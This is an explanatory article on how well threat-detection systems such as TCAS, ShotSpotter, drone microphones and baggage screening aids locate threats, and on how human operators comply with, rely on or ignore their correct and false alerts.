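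The examples must also be independent. The 70,214 images in the CST drone test come from only 60 recordings, and consecutive images of the same drone are nearly identical. The miss rate on these images is therefore a much less reliable estimate of the miss rate at a new site than one based on 70,214 separate flights would be.

Hospitals can keep renewing their test sets because new patients develop sepsis every day. The four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues recorded 7,401 cases, and each could check its own threshold against them. Airports have almost no real bombs to sample, so testers have to make up the threats, and the measured hit rate covers only the kinds they thought to include.

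## Can a system tell where a threat is coming from?

A microphone system can correctly recognise the sound of a drone and still direct its operator to the wrong rooftop. Direction is a separate measurement, so a high detection rate does not show how large the error in direction is.

### How a sensor obtains a bearing

A bearing is the angle from which a signal arrives, measured from a fixed direction such as north or the nose of an aircraft. A single microphone that is equally sensitive in all directions cannot measure a bearing, so systems compare the strength, phase or arrival time of the signal at two or more antennas or microphones.

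Finding a signal's direction by comparing its strength requires directional antennas, which pick up signals best from straight ahead. Suppose one antenna faces north and an identical one faces east. A signal that is equally strong in both comes from the north-east, and one that is stronger in the north-facing antenna comes from closer to north.

Phase is the point a wave has reached in its cycle. Aircraft transponders reply at 1,090 megahertz, which has a wavelength of about 27.5 centimetres. If two antenna elements are a quarter of a wavelength apart, a signal travelling along the line between them reaches the second a quarter of a cycle after the first. A signal from either side, at right angles to that line, reaches both with the same phase.

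Sound is slow enough for a computer to time its arrival. For two microphones,

delay = spacing × sin(angle) / speed of sound

where the angle is zero for a source straight ahead. If the microphones are 1 metre apart, a source 30 degrees to one side gives a delay of about 1.5 milliseconds. A source at the mirror-image angle behind them gives the same delay, so the array needs another microphone off the line to tell front from back. A timing error of 0.1 milliseconds shifts the bearing by about 2 degrees for a source straight ahead, but by about 6 degrees for one 70 degrees to the side.

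The same angular error matters more at longer range:

sideways error = distance × tan(angular error)

A 10-degree error in direction misplaces a source by about 18 metres if it is 100 metres away, and by about 1.8 kilometres if it is 10 kilometres away.

Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, but not those caused by reflections. If a building blocks the direct path, a microphone may receive only the echo from a wall across the street, and every measurement will point to that wall.

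Several simultaneous sources can produce false locations. Suppose two people are shooting and two microphone arrays each report two bearings. The four lines cross at four points, but there is a gun at only two of them. A third array can usually rule out the other two.

A system with too few sensors may not be able to work out a position. One bearing places the source somewhere along a line, and arrival times at two separate microphones place it somewhere along a curve. To fix a point, the system needs a third microphone. Three arrival times are just enough to solve for three unknowns (two map coordinates and the moment the sound was made), so there is no extra measurement to check whether one of the times came from an echo.

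### Why TCAS never tells pilots to turn

TCAS measures another aircraft's distance well but its bearing less reliably. Burgess, Altman and Wood, in *TCAS*, a 1994 article from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, report that the direction-finding antenna was accurate to 1 or 2 degrees in ideal conditions. On an aircraft, however, the wings, tail, engines and other antennas reflect the signal. In a computer model of a Boeing 727, the tail caused errors of more than 20 degrees for signals from directly behind. The trade magazine Microwaves & RF reports that small differences in the frequency of the reply can shift the bearing by up to 1.83 degrees. When TCAS has no bearing at all, the display gives only the other aircraft's distance and relative height, according to *TM 1-1520-218-10*, an aircraft manual.

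An error of a few degrees would be tolerable if TCAS only had to tell pilots where to look. To recommend a turn, it also has to predict how far apart the aircraft will pass. On a steady collision course, the other aircraft's bearing stays constant, while a drifting bearing means that it will miss. The horizontal gap at the closest point is

miss distance = distance² × rate of change of bearing / relative speed

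with the rate in radians per second. Take two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart with a relative speed of 600 knots. If they are going to pass 1 mile apart, the bearing drifts by only 0.38 degrees a second. Burgess and colleagues put the typical error in that rate at 0.24 degrees a second for the 727 alone and 0.66 degrees with two other antennas nearby. In this example, those errors would make the predicted miss distance wrong by about 0.6 and 1.7 miles.

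In the early 1990s, engineers were developing a version called TCAS III that would use bearings in two ways. It would recommend turns, and it would cancel resolution advisories for aircraft that were going to pass at a safe distance. Burgess and colleagues simulated 50,000 encounters for each antenna arrangement:

| Antenna arrangement | Advisories cancelled | Remaining advisories that were turns |
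|---|---|---|
| Perfect bearings | 49% | 33% |
| Boeing 727 | 28% | 20% |
| Boeing 727, another antenna 4 feet away | 14% | 11% |
| Boeing 727, other antennas 2 and 6 feet away | 8% | 10% |

Perfect bearing measurements would have removed half the advisories, but a realistic installation removed perhaps a tenth. TCAS III also had trouble detecting whether a pilot had turned or ignored the advisory. In a simulation with the aircraft 30 seconds from their closest approach, this took 23 seconds. The remaining 7 seconds might be too few for a second instruction, since the pilot and the aircraft can each take 3 to 7 seconds to respond.

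The Federal Aviation Administration announced in September 1993 that it would no longer support TCAS III. It planned instead for aircraft to send each other their positions and velocities, much as they now do with ADS-B. TCAS II continued to issue only climb and descent instructions, which depend on reported altitudes. The drawbacks are that a sudden climb can disrupt the traffic above, and pilots usually lose sight of the other aircraft when they change height.

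The spoken traffic alerts that the NTSB has called for, which would include direction, require much less accuracy. Pilots describe directions as hours on a clock face, 30 degrees apart. An error of 2 degrees would rarely matter, but an error of 20 degrees could cause the alert to give the wrong hour.

### One bullet, two directions

A gun that fires a supersonic bullet produces two loud sounds. The muzzle blast spreads out from the gun, while a shock wave, heard as a crack, comes off the bullet throughout its supersonic flight. The shock wave forms a cone with the bullet at its tip, and the angle between the cone's surface and the bullet's path follows from

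sin(angle) = speed of sound / speed of bullet

When a bullet travels at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, its shock front forms a 30-degree angle with the bullet's path. The front moves at right angles to its own surface, so it travels at 60 degrees to that path.

Suppose a microphone array is 300 metres downrange of a gun and 50 metres to the side of the bullet's path, and the bullet stays at Mach 2. The bullet's crack reaches the array about 0.56 seconds after the shot, from a point on the path 271 metres in front of the gun. The muzzle blast arrives from the gun about a third of a second later. A system that mistakes the crack for the blast would therefore point about 50 degrees away from the shooter.

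A system that can separate the bullet's crack from the muzzle blast can use the delay and angle between them, along with the bullet's approximate speed, to help estimate the distance to the gun. But it may not pick up both sounds. A subsonic bullet produces no crack, and a suppressor muffles the blast but leaves the crack of a supersonic bullet, which doesn't come from the direction of the gun.

### Gunshot alerts in cities

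ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, alerts police to gunfire in more than 170 places, mostly American cities. SoundThinking's *San Francisco's Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology* explains that the sensors are usually on rooftops and that at least three must detect a sound before the system issues an alert. Software calculates where the sound came from using angles and arrival times. An employee then listens to the recording and decides whether it was gunfire.

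Evaluators can check whether a shot occurred, whether the system located it correctly, or whether police found evidence of it. City auditors have mostly measured how often police found evidence. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered 50,176 alerts over 17 months. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. In Reason's *Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes*, Deputy Inspector General Deborah Witzburg described the study as "not about technological accuracy" but about operational value.

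The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 to be unfounded (5%) and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings (82%). Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

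SoundThinking (2024) replied that the audit "measures the wrong thing". The company argues that finding no evidence of a shooting does not show that nobody fired. Revolvers do not eject their casings, casings from shots fired in a car may stay inside it, and victims and witnesses may leave before the police arrive. The company also cites a police estimate that 75–80% of shootings in New York never lead to a 911 call. It considers faster medical help a better measure of the system's value.

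The company is right about the inference. Between 13% and 95% of the June 2023 alerts were true, depending on how many of the unsettled ones were real shots, and the police records cannot narrow that range. The comptroller, Brad Lander, later ignored the distinction between unfounded and unsettled alerts when he complained, in his office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, that the system sends officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". That figure matches the two categories added together for June 2023.

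Estimates of unreported gunfire can contain the opposite mistake. Chicago's inspector general cites a Brookings Institution study in which only 12.4% of shootings in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. That study used ShotSpotter data, so any false alarm that nobody called about would have looked like an unreported shooting.

Comparing alerts with 911 calls about gunfire is fairer, because police have the same difficulty finding evidence after both. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) found that police judged 25% of alerts and 24% of calls unfounded. They wrote reports after 16% of alerts and 14% of calls, and made arrests after less than 1% of either. Police also reached the scene faster after an alert. The controller called 63% of alerts "productive", but that figure includes cases where officers decided no report was needed, so it isn't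 the share of alerts that were true. The comparison suggests that the low rate of evidence isn't specific to the sensors, but it doesn't show that either source is accurate, since residents can also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire from unsuppressed weapons above a certain calibre, and to locate it within 25 metres of the gun. Sound travels 25 metres in about 0.07 seconds, so an echo that takes a slightly longer route can cause an error of that size. Even an alert that meets the standard leaves officers with a circle of nearly 2,000 square metres to search.

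However, the formula that the city uses to check performance is

score = alerts / (alerts + known missed shots + shots wrongly dismissed)

False alarms don't lower ShotSpotter's score, and neither do alerts that put a real shot in the wrong place. In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter issued 102 alerts, missed 18 known shootings and wrongly dismissed two others, for a score of 84%. Another 100 alerts for fireworks would have raised the score to 91%, enough to meet the target.

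The formula also counts only the missed shots that police hear about from someone else. If the police learned of a quarter of ShotSpotter's misses, the true number of misses in Manhattan that month would have been 80, and the score would have been 56% even if every alert was right. Edgeworth Analytics' *Shotspotter 2022 Accuracy Study* has a similar weakness because it relied on ShotSpotter's data and on errors that clients reported.

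None of these figures measures the distance between the reported position and the gun. Testers could measure it by firing guns from surveyed points around a neighbourhood. Comparing reported positions with where officers found casings would be cheaper but would exclude every shot that left no casing.

### From a position to a path or a person

An accurate location soon goes out of date. In June 2023, New York police took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to respond to a ShotSpotter alert. In that time, a person walking away at 1.5 metres a second would get about 350 metres from the gunshot, 14 times the location error the contract allows.

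Repeated measurements can show which way an aircraft or person is heading, but they may change course, and their course does not show their purpose. The Tornado jet that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003 was descending towards the crew because it was returning to base.

An alert's location can also lead police to suspect the wrong people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as an additional reason to stop or search someone there. Even if every alert were accurate, the number of alerts would not connect a particular passer-by with any of the shots.

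The source address on incoming network traffic normally belongs to the last machine that relayed it, so it may not identify the attacker's machine. If an attacker works through a hijacked home router in another country, the victim's log will record the router's address. To trace the attack further, investigators need the router's own records, which may not exist. Blocking the address closes that route but doesn't stop the attacker, and it can also cut off innocent people who share the address. An attacker who floods a target with traffic that needs no reply can also forge the source address.

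### What a wrong cue costs

An alert that points to the wrong place can leave the operator worse off than no alert, because it draws attention to one part of the scene. When the system misses a threat entirely, the operator can still search the whole scene.

Huegli and colleagues tested this with 112 professional airport screeners and analysed data from 99 of them. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 X-ray images of cabin bags, with 15 seconds for each image. A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around suspicious areas. For every screener, it correctly marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alerts. In one group, the wrong alerts were all on harmless bags; in another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image; and in the third, they were split evenly between the two kinds of bag.

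Screeners who received miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than those whose wrong alerts were all on harmless bags. The second group saw no frame on any bag with a knife, so this comparison shows how a miscue affects detection relative to no alert. The miscue group saw a frame on only half of its knife images, so if the frames affected only those images, detection on them was about 16 points lower.

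The group with mixed errors did no better with knives, even though only a quarter of its knife images had a miscue, so distraction within a single image may not fully explain the result. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners whose wrong alerts were always miscues learned to look elsewhere in the bag, while those with mixed errors could not rely on that pattern. Miscues had no clear effect on how well screeners found guns, which are easier to see, and all three groups found at least 90% of the bombs.

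These screeners knew that miscues could occur and recognised many of them. In an earlier experiment with students and black-and-white images, which Huegli and colleagues cite, participants missed most of the knives when the cue was wrong. The effect might also be larger at real checkpoints than in the 2025 study, because 24% of the study's images contained a threat and screeners tend to miss more threats when they are rare. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alert to a second search instead of asking the first screener to judge the alert.

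Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, examined whether a more convincing cue does more harm when it is wrong. They analysed data from 56 students who searched a room for one of 48 similar objects made of toy blocks. The students wore a headset that could overlay an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its location, or a picture of it. For half of the students, 17% of the cues were wrong. On those trials, the target was missing and the cue indicated an object that looked much like it. These were not miscues in the strict sense, because the correct response was to report that the target was absent.

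Without a cue, students were right about 65% of the time. With a correct arrow, they were faster and right 89% of the time, but with a wrong one, their accuracy fell to 13%. They were slower with the picture than with no cue, but their accuracy fell less when the picture was wrong, from 80% to 43%. They had to compare the picture with the objects in the room, whereas they could follow the arrow without checking, which is an example of automation bias.

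The arrow still helped overall. At an error rate of 17%, average accuracy works out to about 76%, compared with 65% without help. If students had behaved the same way at other error rates, the arrow would have been better than no cue whenever it was right more than about 68% of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes as equal, which would be wrong for a soldier using the arrow to find a target. A soldier who follows it to a look-alike could fire at the wrong person, while one who finds nothing can keep looking.

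## When do operators disregard alerts that are right?

Operators can rely too little on a system and respond late, or not at all, when it correctly warns them of a threat. The students who followed a wrong arrow made the opposite mistake by relying too much on their headsets.

### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance means not acting, or not checking, when it gives none.

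Suppose a night guard is doing paperwork beside a fence alarm and a bank of cameras. Going to the fence when the alarm sounds is compliance, and continuing to write without looking at the cameras when it is silent is reliance. A run of false alarms should lower compliance, because the guard has a reason to go to the fence more slowly, but it shouldn't make the guard distrust silence. A missed break-in should lower reliance, because the guard now has a reason to watch the cameras, though not to doubt the alarm when it does sound.

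Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction in an experiment later published as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. The range changed every 30 seconds. One group had no help, and the others heard a voice alert from an aid that was either perfect or right in 60% of trials. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

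| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Average time to report a failure | Students' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

As predicted, students with the miss-prone aid complied with its rare alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid, but they tracked the target less accurately because they kept looking away to check the gauge.

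False alarms lowered compliance, mostly by delaying it. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid. They seem to have checked the gauge before answering. They still reported 93% of the failures the aid correctly announced, compared with 96% in the perfect-aid group.

Contrary to the prediction, false alarms also lowered reliance. In the seconds before any alert, the average tracking error was 243 units with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, a difference that could be due to chance. It was between 98 and 131 with a perfect aid or none. Students whose aid never missed a failure were checking the gauge even while the aid was silent.

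Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole system, that the frequent voice alerts disrupted the tracking task, or that students looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. Looking early made sense because this aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student could therefore be 90% sure of having to judge the gauge within seconds. An operator who gets two alerts a day would have much less reason to prepare for one.

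### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Other experiments disagree about how much each kind of error affects both compliance and reliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone with similar aids, which were also 60% reliable. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive. In a 2009 experiment by Stephen Rice, participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, but each also reduced the other response to a lesser extent.

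Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, tested this again with a target detection task. People were again less willing to rely on an aid prone to false alarms than on one prone to misses. The difference shrank when the false alarms no longer appeared as explicit messages, which supports the idea that people react to how noticeable an error is. People notice a false alarm at once but may never discover a miss.

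*No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* reports an attempt to repeat this result with simulated baggage screening. Participants reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but the kind of error made no general difference to speed or accuracy. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots even judged conflicts better with an alert that was more prone to false alarms. There is fairly good evidence that false alarms can lower both responses, but not that they always do more harm than an equal number of misses.

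The circumstances of an error also affect how people judge a system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants railway image sequences in which a simulated detector had marked some or all of the people near the tracks. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants scored the detector from 0 to 100 on 48 sequences. Some of its misses were plausible, such as a small or half-hidden figure, but others were people in plain sight.

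The plausibility of the errors, their type and the number of images affected all influenced the ratings. The strongest influence was where people stood relative to the tracks, although Müller had told participants that the detector could not take this into account. They rated it lower for missing a person in danger, as if it had also failed to judge risk. Müller measured opinions of the detector, not responses to its alerts, so the study cannot show that a train driver would ignore the next warning. But it suggests that users could form very different opinions of two systems with identical error counts.

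### The cry-wolf effect

People respond less to alerts after repeated false alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect. In experiments by James Bliss, a psychologist who studies alarms, many participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises this work, reporting that people who learned that a system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time complied at roughly those rates.

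This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An operator who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and ignores a quarter of the real threats. If only one alarm in 100 were true, as with the rare-threat detector described earlier, an operator who matched strictly would ignore 99% of the detected threats.

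Operators ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. Dietrich Manzey, Nina Gérard and Rebecca Wiczorek published four experiments in 2014 in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. The share of alarms that were true varied between groups from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the underlying data, those with the least reliable systems ignored many alarms. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. Participants again ignored alarms often when their other work was made more demanding. An operator's response therefore depends on the time and information available for checking as well as on the record of false alarms.

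### How firm is the 70% estimate?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to be better than no aid. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working alone, and scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no clear difference. They fitted a straight line to the scores, which crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, meaning the aid was right in 70% of all cases. The 95% confidence interval ran from 63% to 77%.

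Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated Wickens and Dixon's analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration. Some of the earlier comparisons lacked a proper group without an aid, so they kept nine of the original studies and added three. They also measured the size of each effect in standard deviations, whereas Wickens and Dixon had recorded only whether it was significant. Their line crossed at 65%, close to the first estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

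Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. Among aids that were right 60% to 67% of the time, the effect on performance ranged from a loss of 2.4 standard deviations to a gain of 3.2. The largest losses came from the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, and the largest gains came from a visual search task that participants did on its own, with no help except the aid.

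The measure is also unsuitable for rare threats because it counts every harmless object that the detector correctly ignores as a success. A detector that catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects is 99% reliable, far above the line, even when threats are so rare that only one alert in 100 is true. Rein and colleagues had this problem with Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above the confidence interval if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and below the interval if they counted none of them.

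They also tested whether the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, would be a better measure, but it had no reliable relationship with performance. In one visual search study, only 23% of the alerts were true, yet the aid improved the search considerably. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning about aids that are wrong nearly as often as they are right, in laboratory tasks where targets are common, but it isn't a minimum standard for baggage scanners or intrusion detectors.

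### What false alarms did to intrusion analysts

Axelsson had assumed that a security officer would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes a test of how false alarms affect people who judge security alerts. The participants, mostly recruited from computing courses and mailing lists at a university, played junior analysts. Each judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which the same account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the log-ins, and chose which alerts to pass to a senior analyst. A virtual private network or a mobile phone could cause a false alarm, and participants had a guide to these explanations.

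Half of the alerts were false for one group of 25 people, and 86% (43 out of 50) were false for the other group of 26. Nobody knew the false-alert rate in advance or learned whether their answers were right.

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of true alerts passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of passed-on alerts that were true (precision) | 80% | 33% |
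| Median time for all alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Average share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |

The experiment is usually summarised as showing 47% lower precision and 40% slower work. The drop in precision is 47 percentage points, and most of it follows from Bayes' rule even if the analysts behave the same way. Suppose an analyst passes on 83% of true alerts and 21% of false ones. With 25 of each, about 80% of the alerts passed on are true. With 7 true alerts and 43 false ones, the same analyst's precision falls to about 39%. The group with more false alarms was no less accurate overall, so the extra false alarms had little effect on how well people judged an alert.

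People took 21 seconds over each alert when most were false, and 16 seconds when half were. This difference is harder to dismiss, since both groups judged the same number of alerts. The slower group may have taken longer because they distrusted the system, or because they had seen too few real attacks to learn what one looked like.

The experiment showed no sign of a strong cry-wolf effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. On average, the first group passed on 78% of true alerts and the second group 69%. The difference was not statistically significant, but each person in the second group saw only seven true alerts. The session lasted an hour at most, and nothing competed for the participants' attention. Passing on a doubtful alert also had no downside for them, whereas on a real team each one takes up a senior analyst's time.

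### Why controllers seem to ignore the right alerts

Laboratory results led Wickens to expect a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers too. In 2009, he and another team published a study of 495 conflict alerts from American centres that control aircraft between airports. They used recorded flight tracks to work out which alerts were true and what the controllers had done. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, but the share varied from 28% to 58% across centres.

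Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers there responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded, as Allendoerfer and colleagues had found.

These findings fit the laboratory results once we consider what other evidence the operators had. A controller watches the aircraft continuously and knows what instructions they have received, so the alert may add nothing. Bliss's participants had little besides the alarm, and Dixon's students had to look away from one task to check the other. Manzey's experiments support this explanation most directly, because they changed access to information while keeping the alarm the same.

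Douer and Meyer set out how a perfectly rational operator would combine the two sources. The rule is the one for a machine's threshold, with the positive predictive value (PPV) in place of the base rate, because the alert has already raised the probability of a threat. The operator should act when

likelihood ratio of the operator's own evidence > ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

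If 1% of alerts are true and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 0.1. The operator should then respond unless what they see is more than ten times as likely with a harmless object as with a threat. A controller who sees that two aircraft have passed each other and are flying apart has much stronger evidence than this, and can reasonably ignore the alert. If the controller has no time to look, they should respond, even though the alert is almost certainly false.

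The rule requires the operator's evidence to be independent of the machine's. If both depend on the same faulty radar track, looking at the display adds little. People also tend to give their own judgement too much weight. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, participants who were poor at a classification task made too little use of a system that was better at it. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar result with a fairly sensitive aid (d′ = 3). People using the aid performed at close to the level of the least efficient strategy modelled for combining two opinions, and they combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

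Every centre in the field study had many false alerts, so comparing centres cannot show how controllers would behave with very few. The study also does not cover a system in which 99% of alerts are false.

### Alarms that people switch off

Ignoring an alert after looking at the evidence differs from silencing the alarm in advance, because a silenced alarm doesn't prompt the operator to look. Cazares collects three cases from newspaper reports.

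On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. The ship had equipment that detected the radar signals of approaching aircraft and missiles, but someone had turned off its audible alarm because the frequent beeps bothered him. Its visual warning appeared while the operator was looking away. The same year, an Amtrak train collision near Baltimore killed 15 people, by the count at the time. Investigators found tape wrapped around the warning whistle in a locomotive cab.

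In 2006, controllers at Los Angeles International Airport turned off the sound of a radar alert after a false alarm. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet, the airport's closest call on the ground in two years. A working alarm might not have changed the outcome. But when operators silence an alarm because it annoys them, they can remove a safeguard for everyone who depends on it, including people who never heard the false alarms.

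### When pilots do not follow TCAS

Pilots have much less room for judgement with a TCAS resolution advisory than controllers have with a conflict alert. The pilots have seconds to act, may be in cloud or darkness, and cannot see which advisory the other crew has received, so the rules require them to follow their own immediately.

Many pilots do not respond to advisories from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, as its designers assumed. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported on pilots' responses to advisories in the Boston area. Only 13% of the responses were as prompt and as strong as those assumed in the TCAS software. In 63%, the pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently. In the other 24%, they moved in the opposite direction to the advisory.

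Pilots who don't follow an advisory often say that they could see the other aircraft, that a controller had given them a different instruction, or that they thought the advisory was unnecessary. Any of these reasons can be sound, and advisories are common when crews are already keeping safely clear of each other by eye. But a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, as the helicopter crew near Reagan National probably was, and it is hard to judge by eye whether a distant aircraft is slightly higher or lower. Moving against an advisory is more dangerous than doing nothing, because the two TCAS units have coordinated opposite manoeuvres, and a pilot who descends when told to climb may be descending with the other aircraft.

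### The collision over Überlingen

Operators disregarded a correct alert on the night of 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, under the control of the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide in Zurich. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system, but they collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

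A single controller was working two positions while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his display and put the main telephone lines out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own system about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory for them to climb and one for the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb advisory, but the crew had already started to descend. The controller, who did not know about the advisories, then repeated his instruction. He also told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. Both aircraft kept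 descending and collided.

The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions, and the controller had given his first and then repeated it. Nothing suggests that the crew took the TCAS advisory for a false alarm, and the cry-wolf effect does not explain their decision. The German investigators named the crew's decision to keep descending against TCAS and the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time as immediate causes. They also found that the rules on TCAS, from international organisations down to the airline's own manuals, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Skyguide had tolerated the practice of leaving one controller alone at night.

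In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets came very close to each other over Suruga Bay after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS alert to climb. The violent manoeuvre that avoided a collision injured about 100 people.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, revised its procedures to remove the ambiguity. The new procedures required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre against one. After a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot says the conflict is over. Crews therefore do not have to decide in half a minute whether to follow the controller or the advisory.

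Engineers also changed the software, because some crews would still respond wrongly. The version in use over Überlingen could reverse an advisory if the other aircraft did not comply, but not reliably when both aircraft were descending at almost the same height. Version 7.1 detects that situation and can reverse the advisory, so that the crew obeying TCAS climbs away from the other aircraft. It also replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had misunderstood, changing their vertical speed in the wrong direction, with "Level off, level off". European rules required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

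## When do operators follow alerts that are wrong?

Pilots must obey a TCAS resolution advisory at once, but on 1 March 2025 several crews approaching Reagan National Airport received advisories about aircraft that did not exist.

### The false advisories near Reagan National

A month after the collision over the Potomac, crews received false alerts from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that they were on a visual approach along the river. One alert came at about 1,200 feet, not far above the height at which TCAS II stops giving resolution advisories. In a letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), two senior Democrats counted ten false resolution advisories and three go-arounds (abandoned landings) in the first week of March. The crews that landed had not necessarily disobeyed an advisory, since an advisory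 can require only a slower descent.

The FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had switched on at a nearby military site. According to the letter, the FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, but the Secret Service operated it outside the agreed limits without notifying the FAA. FlightGlobal reported that Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing the Navy had been using the same band as TCAS despite earlier FAA warnings, and that the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account. The Secret Service denied testing anything that day.

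TCAS finds other aircraft by radio, so the crews had no quick way to tell interference from a real aircraft. Looking out and seeing nothing would have been weak evidence that an alert was false. In the January collision, the jet's crew did not detect the helicopter until a second before impact.

Requiring pilots to obey advisories immediately leads to some needless manoeuvres, but a collision would be much worse. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary go-around, obeying is the better choice when it would prevent a collision in more than about one advisory in 100,000. If pilots could disregard advisories they doubted, they would sometimes disregard correct ones.

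The rule has drawbacks. A go-around adds traffic to busy airspace, and pilots who often received false advisories at one airport might start to doubt the true ones. But the fault was in how the radio spectrum was used, and more sceptical pilots would not have fixed it.

### How to tell bias from reasonable deference

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, in which the operator acts on a wrong alert or recommendation despite contradicting evidence. Too much reliance leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses an event because the system was silent. Researchers also call it complacency when operators check a system too little because it usually works.

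*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. We can test for it by comparing the operator's choice with the best choice given all the evidence available at the time, since a bad outcome does not prove that the operator was biased.

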